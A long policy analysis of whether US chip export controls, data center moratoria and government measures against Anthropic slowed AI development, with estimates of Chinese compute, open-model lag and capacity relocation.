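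Chinese factories have added less. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. China's factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so they make these chips with older equipment and more waste.

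Memory may limit Huawei even more than processors do. AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and the United States restricted sales of such memory to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight, so this would supply 250,000 chips, well under half of the reported plan. Huawei would have to use stockpiled memory for the rest. Foreign chipmakers could in principle fill the gap in processors, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule narrows the ways they can make advanced chips for designers without US approval.

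Chinese chips have problems besides limited supply. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei's to run the model. Running a finished model depends less than training does on the connections between chips and on software. If Huawei's chips run models, they free Nvidia chips for training, so they have some effect on the most capable Chinese models even without being used to train them.

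### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the standard example of a developer that overcame the controls through efficiency. It reported in December 2024 that the final training run of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, less than two months on its 2,048 H800 chips. That figure excludes earlier experiments. DeepSeek wrote its own low-level software to get around the H800's slow links, and it had bought the chips while the rules allowed it. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule set its limit in the wrong place, but weaker evidence of what a developer could do without such chips.

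Jack Sanderson and colleagues tested that point more directly in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They divided advances in language models into compute-independent ones, which improve efficiency at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which mainly help developers with a lot of compute. The second group includes mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each word. They measured each advance by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which the plain model's training compute would have to increase to get the same improvement.

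They then trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with and without the advances. Compute-independent techniques, such as a better way to encode word order and a faster way to calculate the same attention step, together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent techniques made the smallest models worse than the plain model, but the gap closed as size increased.

To compare such a gain with a shortage of chips, it helps to convert both into time. Let *effective compute* be a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and suppose that at the frontier it grows by a factor of g every year. A developer with 1/k of the leader's effective compute then trails by

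d = 12 · log(k) / log(g) months

If g is 10, a round number for illustration, having half the compute means a delay of 3.6 months, and having a tenth means a delay of a year. A 3.5-fold gain is then equivalent to about 6.5 months.

But these gains help a developer catch up only if the leader lacks them, and US developers also use the compute-independent techniques in the experiment, all of which had been public for years. Researchers also need compute to find new techniques (see the section on withdrawing researchers). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of DeepSeek's best-known savings come from the group of advances that help more at larger scale. The experiment used tiny models, so it is weak evidence of how large the gains are in frontier training, but it does support the narrower conclusion that limits on chips cannot stop all progress.

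There is some evidence that the controls pushed Chinese researchers towards efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less computation. They also found that, around major US policy events, the weekly number of copies developers made of each language-model project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

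Comparing the two countries controls for anything that affected both, such as general excitement about a new kind of model, but not for what happened only in China. Chinese companies such as Alibaba were releasing many open models during the same period, and the government was promoting open-source software for its own reasons. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association. Another limitation is that they measured activity, and a developer who copies a project has not necessarily produced a better model.

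### Learning from US models

A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which AI researchers call distillation. This saves compute because the developer doesn't have to search for good answers itself, and the stronger model generates them on its owner's chips. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody outside these companies knows how much this improved their models.

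Distillation works best for a developer that is close behind. It brings the student model towards the teacher's level but gives little help in going beyond it. A Chinese developer that relies on it will therefore tend to stay a few months behind, and more chips might not change that much as long as it has a model to copy. The fewer chips a developer has, the more it gains from answers computed on someone else's chips, so limits on access to US models should matter more while chip controls are in force.

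### How far behind Chinese models are

Most regular measurements compare *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. This roughly compares China with the United States, because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed ones are American. For each open model, analysts find the earlier date when a closed model first scored as well.

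On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, in early September, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so an average over a long period is more informative than a single reading. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects such averages and adds separate estimates for particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests how well models can attack computer systems. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from those whose questions are secret.

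| Measure | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average, October 2025 | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| General index, average, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General index, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Secret benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Cybersecurity, most of 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
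| Cybersecurity, 2026 models | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

The lag is longest on secret benchmarks and in cybersecurity. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so the general indexes may understate the lag. In a joint British and American test from July 2026, the gap in cybersecurity was wide on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit recent flaws in a browser component, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

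The trend in the gap is harder to establish than its present size. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall in the performance gap between US and Chinese systems from nine to two percent within 13 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that tracks a single index, shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later shrinking to between two and three and a half months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap at almost the same time as that peak, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

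The difference comes largely from the choice of test. The personal page rates V3 as equal to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, while SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* rates it almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out two months later. Choosing between two reasonable tests can therefore change the measured lag by two months, and the whole lag today is only about three. K3.1 Pro's ranking also depends on the test. Raschka's index put it level with Claude Fable 5.1, but on another index from the same company it scored 55 at its October launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

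These measurements also exclude unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. US developers have stronger unreleased models, so the frontier is probably further ahead than the indexes show.

### Why the gap cannot show what the controls did

The three-month gap does not show whether the controls worked, because it is the combined result of several factors that nobody can observe separately. Critics nevertheless conclude from it that the controls failed, while supporters conclude that they are what keeps China from catching up.

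Take some level of capability. Say that US developers reach it on date A and Chinese developers on date B, and that without controls they would have reached it on dates A\* and B\*. Then

B − A = (B − B\*) + (B\* − A\*) − (A − A\*)

The measured gap equals the delay that the controls caused in China, plus the gap that would have existed without them, minus the delay that they caused in the United States. If the controls delayed Chinese developers by four months, China would otherwise have led by two months, and the redirected chips sped up US developers by one month, the gap would be 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 months. It would also be three months if the controls had no effect and China would have been three months behind anyway.

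In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The controls don't restrict Amazon, which can buy any chip and makes its own. Amazon may not have been trying to match the best closed models, but its lag suggests that a three-month lag like Kimi's could have causes other than a shortage of chips.

Delays also make the effects of the rules hard to judge. The H800 could be sold legally for about a year after the first controls, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad for four years, so the models of 2024 and 2025 ran partly on hardware that the rules did not yet cover. Any effect of the 2026 loosening will also be delayed, since developers need time to install H200s and train on them. A narrower gap in 2025 therefore could not show that the 2023 rules had failed, and a wider one in 2027 would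 not by itself show that the November rule had worked.

Direct evidence of a shortage is more useful, though piecemeal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. US companies were also short of chips that year, but as far as is publicly known, none of the biggest had to turn away new customers for its main product so soon after a launch.

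A shortage of compute for serving customers may hurt training later. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. He also expects closed developers to pull ahead in training directly on feedback from their users. A developer that has to turn users away loses both their revenue and their feedback.

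### Did the controls make China self-reliant?

The most common argument against the controls is that they created the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. If China could buy the best Nvidia chips, its developers would have little reason to use Huawei's, and Huawei would have less revenue to spend on improving them. In the leakage model's terms, the excluded buyer responds by becoming a producer. The simple formula for the relocation share leaves out this form of induced entry.

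Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which the restrictions appear to have pushed Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with domestic technology. Huawei's planned output for 2026 was also several times the maximum Kessler had given for 2025.

Other evidence suggests that China would have tried to replace US chips even without the controls. Its five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 made technological self-reliance a national priority before the controls of October 2022. The United States had by then restricted individual companies, including Huawei, so the plans were not entirely independent of US policy. Clearer evidence came in the summer of 2025, when the United States let Nvidia sell the H20 again and Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. If China had been replacing US chips only because they were scarce, the authorities would have welcomed the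 H20. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, because private companies that preferred Nvidia had to try Chinese chips.

The argument also holds only if the new Chinese chips replace what the controls withheld, and so far they don't. The best evidence is what Chinese buyers will pay. In 2026 Chinese companies were paying black-market premiums for Nvidia's B300 chips and signing large rental contracts abroad. They would not have paid these premiums or accepted the legal risk if Huawei could have supplied enough equivalent chips.

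That finding supports the opposing claim that China would be further ahead without controls, but only in compute. Estimating the effect on capability requires an assumption. In the illustrative conversion above, a developer whose best legal chip was an H20 instead of an H200 would, with the same number of chips, have 1/6.7 of the compute and trail by an extra ten months. A lag of three or four months in released models means that Chinese developers recovered much of any such loss, through rented and diverted chips, better methods, or learning from US models. Without controls they would probably have reached each level somewhat earlier. It is much less certain that they would have passed the United States, because distillation helps a developer catch up but not move ahead.

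The two claims also apply to different years. A new advanced factory takes four to five years to begin production, so those that China planned in response to the October 2022 rules would start in 2026 or 2027. The controls have hampered Chinese developers from the start, while most of the growth in Chinese supply is still to come. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2028 has reason to favour the controls even if they will eventually strengthen Huawei. Chinese factories matter more to someone who expects those advances in the late 2030s. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment delay the growth in Chinese supply, and the length of that delay is probably the most important unknown in the dispute.

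### Where the withheld chips went

At least three things happened to the chips that China did not get. Some were made for China and at first had no other buyer. When the United States required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it could no longer use, which Jin and colleagues cite as evidence that the controls disrupted the market. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. For a short time the rest were almost lost from the global supply, although a chip this slow would have added little to frontier training anywhere.

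Factory capacity was easier to redirect, because TSMC can use the same production lines for many customers' chips. US officials recognized this in the January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that making H200s for China will not use capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. The requirement makes sense only if making a chip for China can mean making one fewer for an American customer, which is roughly true during a shortage.

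The third case was rented capacity. The chips behind $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business already exist or are on order, and their owners need new customers. The thousands of B300s that went on sale in November are probably part of the same adjustment. Many of these machines are in Southeast Asia, and US developers can rent them. They will contribute to frontier AI development only where they form large clusters with fast links.

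Research on export controls in general has found much less redirection. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied US companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers ended relationships with those customers and also with Chinese companies the controls did not cover, and they did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the lost business. The suppliers' shares lost about $130 billion in value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell. In most industries, then, excluding Chinese buyers seems to have reduced US suppliers' sales.

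AI chips differ from the products in the study because buyers were already waiting for them. The suppliers in the study had spare capacity or products that nobody else wanted, as Nvidia did with the H20. For Nvidia's main chips, the lost Chinese orders freed supply for other customers, and the company's revenue kept growing. Before the October 2023 rule, China and the other restricted countries accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. If total output was fixed and other customers received all of that share, they got 25 to 33 percent more chips than they otherwise would have.

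With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that much additional compute would bring the frontier forward by 1.2 to 1.5 months. The true figure is probably lower, since Chinese companies kept buying permitted chips, renting others abroad and obtaining restricted ones. Even a smaller effect would be a speedup, because the controls kept chips from companies behind the frontier, and the companies that gained those chips included every frontier developer.

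The controls may also have sped up or slowed progress at the frontier in other ways. DeepSeek published detailed accounts of how it trained its models, and US developers could adopt whatever was new in them. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at US companies show only a modest preference for American open models over Chinese ones in their published work. If the controls encouraged this openness and the search for more efficient methods, some of the benefit went to leading US developers. Fear of a close Chinese rival may also make US developers less willing to slow down, and a wider gap would reduce that pressure. None of these effects has a reliable estimate.

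The balance could change once chip factories catch up with demand, because lost Chinese orders will then shrink the world's supply of chips instead of freeing chips for US companies. By then the factories China started after 2022 should also be producing, and their output will offset part of the reduction.

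## Bans on building data centers

AI chips need buildings that power and cool them, so governments can also limit AI by banning those buildings. But owners of chips meant for a blocked site can install them wherever construction is still legal. A ban's effect on AI therefore depends largely on how much territory it covers. Hundreds of US towns and counties have adopted restrictions, New York has paused large projects across the state, and Singapore did the same nationwide from 2019 to 2022. Two members of Congress want a ban across the entire United States.

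Most local opponents object to higher power bills, water use and noise, and are not trying to slow AI. Only the proposal in Congress explicitly aims to do that.

A ban also has little effect unless buildings are scarce. If C is the number of chips that developers own and P is the number that finished buildings can power, the number in use is

U = min(C, P)

Blocking a data center doesn't reduce the computing power in use as long as the remaining buildings can run all the available chips. But in late 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said his company had chips it could not plug in. Buildings were still scarce in 2026, though chips were scarce too. The property firm CBRE found that only 1.4 percent of data center capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of the year (Vincent, 2026). With so little spare capacity, blocking a building can leave chips idle until another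 one is ready.

### Towns and counties

Local governments in 445 US counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centers by October 2026, 534 of them that year, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026). Some are short, such as the 180-day pause on applications for very large data centers that Birmingham, Alabama, began in March 2026. In November, voters rejected all 42 data center proposals on local ballots.

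Miklian matched the restrictions to 2,191 projects and found that a restriction was most likely to prevent construction if it was adopted within six months of the project's announcement. After six months, the developer has often bought land and obtained permits. This comparison cannot fully separate a restriction's effect from the project's weakness, since a developer with doubtful financing may be easier to stop.

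Other bans fail. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). A Texas county withdrew what was apparently the state's first moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026).

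Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped or slowed. Data Center Watch, a research project, has the longest series. *Q1 2026* (2026) gives its figures for early 2026, Fortune reports the project's total for 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports its total for the second quarter of 2026. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) uses a narrower count of outright cancellations by the data service Heatmap Pro. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites the firm Relae for the third quarter of 2026.

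| Period | Counted by | Projects | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 blocked or stalled | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | 25 cancelled | at least 4.7 gigawatts |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | at least 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 stopped | $64 billion |

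AI developers lost less than these numbers suggest. Fortune counted just over 20 outright cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the 75 projects in Data Center Watch's count for that quarter were probably only delayed. Even a cancelled project may return. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) examined 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. In 20 cases the developer withdrew before a formal vote. Google withdrew in Indianapolis minutes before the council was due to decide, which let it apply again after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a refusal.

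None of these organisations records how much of the blocked capacity developers later built elsewhere. Miklian writes that opponents have stopped or relocated hundreds of projects, without separating the two, and suggests following each developer's next proposals to find out where the search leads. Until someone does, the relocation share for local bans is a guess. The consequences of different guesses are easy to work out, however. Let s be the share of blocked capacity that developers rebuild elsewhere, d the delay in years, and H the number of years under consideration. The average share of the planned capacity that is missing over that period is

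(1 − s) + s · d/H

If developers replace 90 percent of the cancelled capacity one year late, an average of 28 percent is missing over five years. For the 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025, that is about 1.3 gigawatts. If they replace only half, also a year late, the average loss is 60 percent, or about 2.8 gigawatts.

Gizmodo compares the 4.7 gigawatts canceled in one year with a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF that US data centers will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. The canceled capacity is about 4 percent of that. Ten such years would remove 47 gigawatts if no projects moved elsewhere, so the effect of cancellations depends heavily on whether they do.

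### The Memphis case

The best-known example of a move involves xAI, which has its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that a project opposed in Memphis moved across the state line, and cites a January 2026 news report on xAI's plan for a $20 billion data center in Mississippi. It points out that the people of Memphis still breathe the same air and drink the same water. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the technology industry, argues from such cases that local bans push developers into neighbouring districts with weaker rules and that only a federal ban can prevent this.

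The move made little difference to AI as a whole. xAI kept its Memphis site and added capacity a few miles away. The case is weaker evidence of the effect of opposition alone, because a company may also cross a state line for cheaper land, easier permits or tax breaks. It is also only one case, and xAI builds unusually fast, so it could probably change sites more easily than most companies.

Data centers can move more easily than most industrial projects because their customers rarely care where they are. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models what happens when developers build AI data centers in regions with more energy and send the work there over networks. In the model, this relieves much of the pressure on crowded grids and cuts carbon dioxide emissions from new capacity by 37.9 percent. The paper argues for relocation on economic and environmental grounds, but it also implies that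 a developer shut out of one region would often find a workable site in another, at least where governments let data cross their borders.

Local bans could still add up. Miklian found that when one county restricts data centers, its neighbours become more likely to do the same, so developers lose their nearest alternatives first. In November 2026 even Loudoun County, Virginia, the centre of the US industry, paused new approvals for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Each new ban lowers s a little and raises d.

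Opposition to data centers has not stopped the industry's growth so far. Vincent reports record construction in the first half of 2026, with capacity in the main markets reaching 10.9 gigawatts and Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia in the amount under construction. Opposition in Virginia may have contributed to Atlanta's rise, since Virginia accounted for 11 of Gutierrez's 46 projects, but power supply and land prices also affect where companies build.

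Some estimates suggest much larger disruption. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late. SemiAnalysis, which follows individual sites, rejects such estimates. It accepts that some projects are late or cancelled, but argues that the estimates include unfounded announcements and rely on mistaken assumptions about how long construction takes. Its forecast for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, matched CoreWeave's guidance of 1.7 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2026. If SemiAnalysis is right, many of the missing data centers were never going to open on the announced date, and banning them would have little additional effect.

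### New York's pause and Maine's veto

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first US state to pause large data centers. Executive Order 62 applies to sites that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that it suspends only the environmental permits that the state's Department of Environmental Conservation has discretion to refuse. Towns and counties can still issue permits, so a project can go ahead if it needs no such state permit or if the department had declared its application complete before July 14. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research.

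The pause ends when another state department finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed end date.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4. It classes data centers of 20 megawatts or more as large and adds requirements on renewable energy, labour standards and public hearings, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Six months later the bill had still not reached Governor Hochul, and campaigners were urging her to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

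Either threshold would cover a site built to train frontier models, which needs hundreds of megawatts. A developer could avoid the order by building several 49-megawatt sites, but they would not form one large training cluster.

New York's moratorium order cites requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections, more than 8 of which arrived in 2025. These requests overstate the capacity that would have been built, because developers often ask for power in several places before choosing one. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the state's planned data centers at $10 billion, with many at an early stage. At roughly $10 million per megawatt for buildings and power equipment, excluding chips, that is about one gigawatt. New York was never a leading location, partly because commercial electricity costs more there than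 almost anywhere else in North America, so some of the projects would probably have gone elsewhere even without the moratorium.

There is no public record of where the New York projects went. AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026), an opinion article published soon after the order, predicts that every gigawatt New York refuses will be built in Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas. This is plausible for most of the chips involved, because a company that has already ordered them will want to use them. But the article presents it as certain, and Virginia became less welcoming within months, when Loudoun County announced its pause. A developer that moves also has to find land and wait for a new grid connection. The New York projects were at an early stage, though, and a company that has not started building loses little by leaving.

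Maine's legislature passed what could have been the first statewide pause on building data centers, covering those of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She said she would otherwise have supported a pause. The veto left decisions to individual communities, which can be just as effective against a single project. Gutierrez's list of stopped or stalled projects includes one at Bates Mill in Maine. Maine has hardly any large data centers, so a state ban would have removed sites that few frontier developers were planning to use.

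### Singapore and Johor

Singapore offers a longer record because its pause lasted from 2019 to January 2022. The government stopped approving new data centers because existing ones used about 7 percent of the country's electricity and Singapore has little land or renewable energy. Developers who wanted to stay near their customers could build instead in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait.

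The research firm DC Byte put Johor's data center capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024. The 2024 figure includes sites under construction and firm or early plans; a few hundred megawatts were running that year. People often cite this growth as proof that the pause simply pushed the industry across the border.

Singapore's pause can explain only part of Johor's data center capacity. Singapore had approved about 770 megawatts on state industrial land over five years, or roughly 150 a year. At that pace, the three-year pause would have displaced about 460 megawatts. Even if every displaced project went to Johor, that is 35 percent of Johor's 2024 total. Singapore also remained selective after 2022, awarding only 80 megawatts in its first round of new approvals. If we count all five years from 2019 to 2024 as restricted and subtract those 80 megawatts, the displaced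 amount rises to about 690 megawatts, or 53 percent.

These figures are rough. Demand rose quickly after 2022, so developers might have asked for more than 150 megawatts a year, but Singapore's shortage of land and power would have limited approvals even without a formal pause. Much of Johor's expansion came after the pause ended, when developers wanted cheap land and power for much larger sites than Singapore could have offered.

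Most of the new capacity served cloud and internet companies, which rent out computing and store data for businesses and consumers across the region. No leading AI developer was training its best models in Singapore in 2019, so the pause neither slowed nor moved the development of the most advanced AI. But the capacity in Johor did not move back to Singapore when the pause ended, and some of the buildings there later filled with AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rented. Data center developers had first chosen Johor because it was close to Singapore, but the site became useful for other reasons.

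### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. It would stop construction of AI data centers across the United States until Congress passes laws ensuring that AI is safe, that workers share in its economic gains, and that data centers do not raise utility prices or harm communities and the environment. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow AI development until democratic institutions catch up. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. It would also ban the expansion of existing data centers (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

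The bill has little prospect of becoming law soon. Noor wrote in March, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, that the Senate was highly unlikely to pass it. Support has grown since then. In November, several incoming House leaders urged a national moratorium, including Jim McGovern, a cosponsor of the bill and the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee.

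A national ban would stop a project like xAI's from moving to another state, such as Mississippi, but not from moving to Canada. To address this, the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment. Noor notes that this covers AI chips and that China is among the countries affected. Sanders's office says the purpose is to stop a global race to build AI that destroys jobs or endangers humanity.

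In the leakage model, a moratorium on building data centers removes US data centers as buyers of chips, and the export clause removes most of the other buyers who would take those chips instead. Economists have proposed combining limits on supply and demand for oil, but neither part of this bill limits how many chips factories may make.

### How much leakage the export clause would stop

The clause would stop very little if it covered only goods that physically leave the United States. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and a server maker in Asia can deliver finished machines to Malaysia without anything passing through an American port.

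US law already has a way around this in the foreign direct product rule, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence for goods made abroad with US technology or software. The chip controls on China rely on this rule. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses US equipment, so enforcing the clause through the rule would cover almost all advanced chips.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two cases. Suppose factories that depend on US technology make 100 units of AI chips a year, 70 for the United States and 30 for other countries. Under the moratorium, US operators can still use 20 units to replace old chips in existing buildings, which leaves 50 without a US site. Data centers abroad have room for 15 of these in the first year and for 45 by the third, as new buildings open.

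| Policy | Units installed, year 1 | Units installed, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No moratorium | 100 | 100 |
| Moratorium, no export clause | 65 | 95 |
| Clause covers only goods leaving the US | about 65 | about 95 |
| Clause covers foreign-made chips too | 20 | 20 |

Without an effective clause, foreign sites replace 30 percent of the lost US installations in the first year and 90 percent in the third. The narrow version would change almost nothing. The broad version would stop this replacement completely and also take away the 30 units that other countries would have bought anyway, which would reduce the use of advanced chips worldwide.

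The broad version would be weaker in practice because the clause exempts countries with comparable safeguards, which need not include a moratorium. A government that wanted the chips could pass laws on AI safety, labour and the environment and then build as many data centers as it liked. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez might accept that outcome, since the chips would go to places with rules, but it would still be leakage that weakened the slowdown in AI. If countries that together could host 40 of the 80 remaining units qualified, half of the worldwide cut would disappear.

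Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands would also have to accept a US rule that shut their companies out of their largest market. They might cooperate less than they have over China, and manufacturers would have a strong reason to replace American equipment. Replacing it would take years, as China's efforts have shown, so the clause would work best at the start.

The clause would not affect existing capacity. Data centers and chips already abroad would keep running, and US developers could rent them. Existing sites in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing takes place, would also stay open. A developer could move chips from serving customers to training its next model, though it would lose some revenue. It might also replace old chips with newer ones. Epoch AI has estimated that the best AI chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, so a site with a fixed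 power supply can keep increasing its computing power if the law permits replacements. The House bill's ban on expanding existing data centers does not obviously cover replacing chips. AI Now Institute describes the legislation as also stopping "updates", and if that included new chips in old buildings, the moratorium would be much stricter than a ban on construction.

### Would a moratorium hand the lead to China?

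Most other countries could not quickly build the data centers displaced by a US ban, although the usual objection to any national ban is that they would. Large data centers take years to build, and a country that received many displaced projects at once would need new power plants and grid connections for them. A moratorium without an effective export clause would therefore slow the growth of computing power for the first year or two, even if every displaced project eventually found a site.

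The same American companies would probably buy the displaced chips and install them in Canada, Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia. The chips would not go to China, because existing US export controls would still apply. The United States would lose control over part of its computing capacity to the host governments, which is a real drawback, but the leading developers would still be American.

The objection is stronger against a moratorium with a broad export clause, because American developers could not install new chips abroad while Huawei would keep making its own. China is limited by chips rather than power, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone.

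How long the American advantage would last depends on the size of the starting gap and on how fast each side grows. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found about 75 percent of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so the ratio is approximate. If Chinese computing power grows by a factor of a each year and American computing power by a factor of b, China catches up after

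T = log(5) / log(a/b) years

| Growth of Chinese computing power | US computing power frozen | US grows 40% a year by replacing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 4.0 years | 23 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Triples every year | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

Tripling would be difficult for China, which depends on Huawei's limited production, especially since the clause would also end sales of Nvidia's H200. Doubling seems more plausible as its new factories begin to produce.

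Computing power isn't the only thing that determines who leads, though. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so if American progress slowed, Chinese developers could catch up well before the dates in the table. Pulling ahead would be harder because they would no longer have stronger models to learn from.

The length of the moratorium matters most, and the bill sets no end date. The ban would last until Congress passed the required laws. If that took a year, Chinese developers would have little time to take advantage of the pause. If it took five years, the American advantage in computing power could be gone, unless American operators had been allowed to replace their chips. Any foreign data centers that the clause had failed to prevent would also be running by then.

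## US government measures against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk and barred it from military work. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two strongest models.

Anthropic was at or near the frontier throughout, so cutting off its compute or researchers could have delayed AI by up to the length of its lead. But both measures mainly limited who could use its models and left it free to buy chips. The data center capacity that other US developers gave up in 2025 and 2026 is a better guide to where Anthropic's compute would have gone.

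### The dispute over military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, where it was available through the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

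According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

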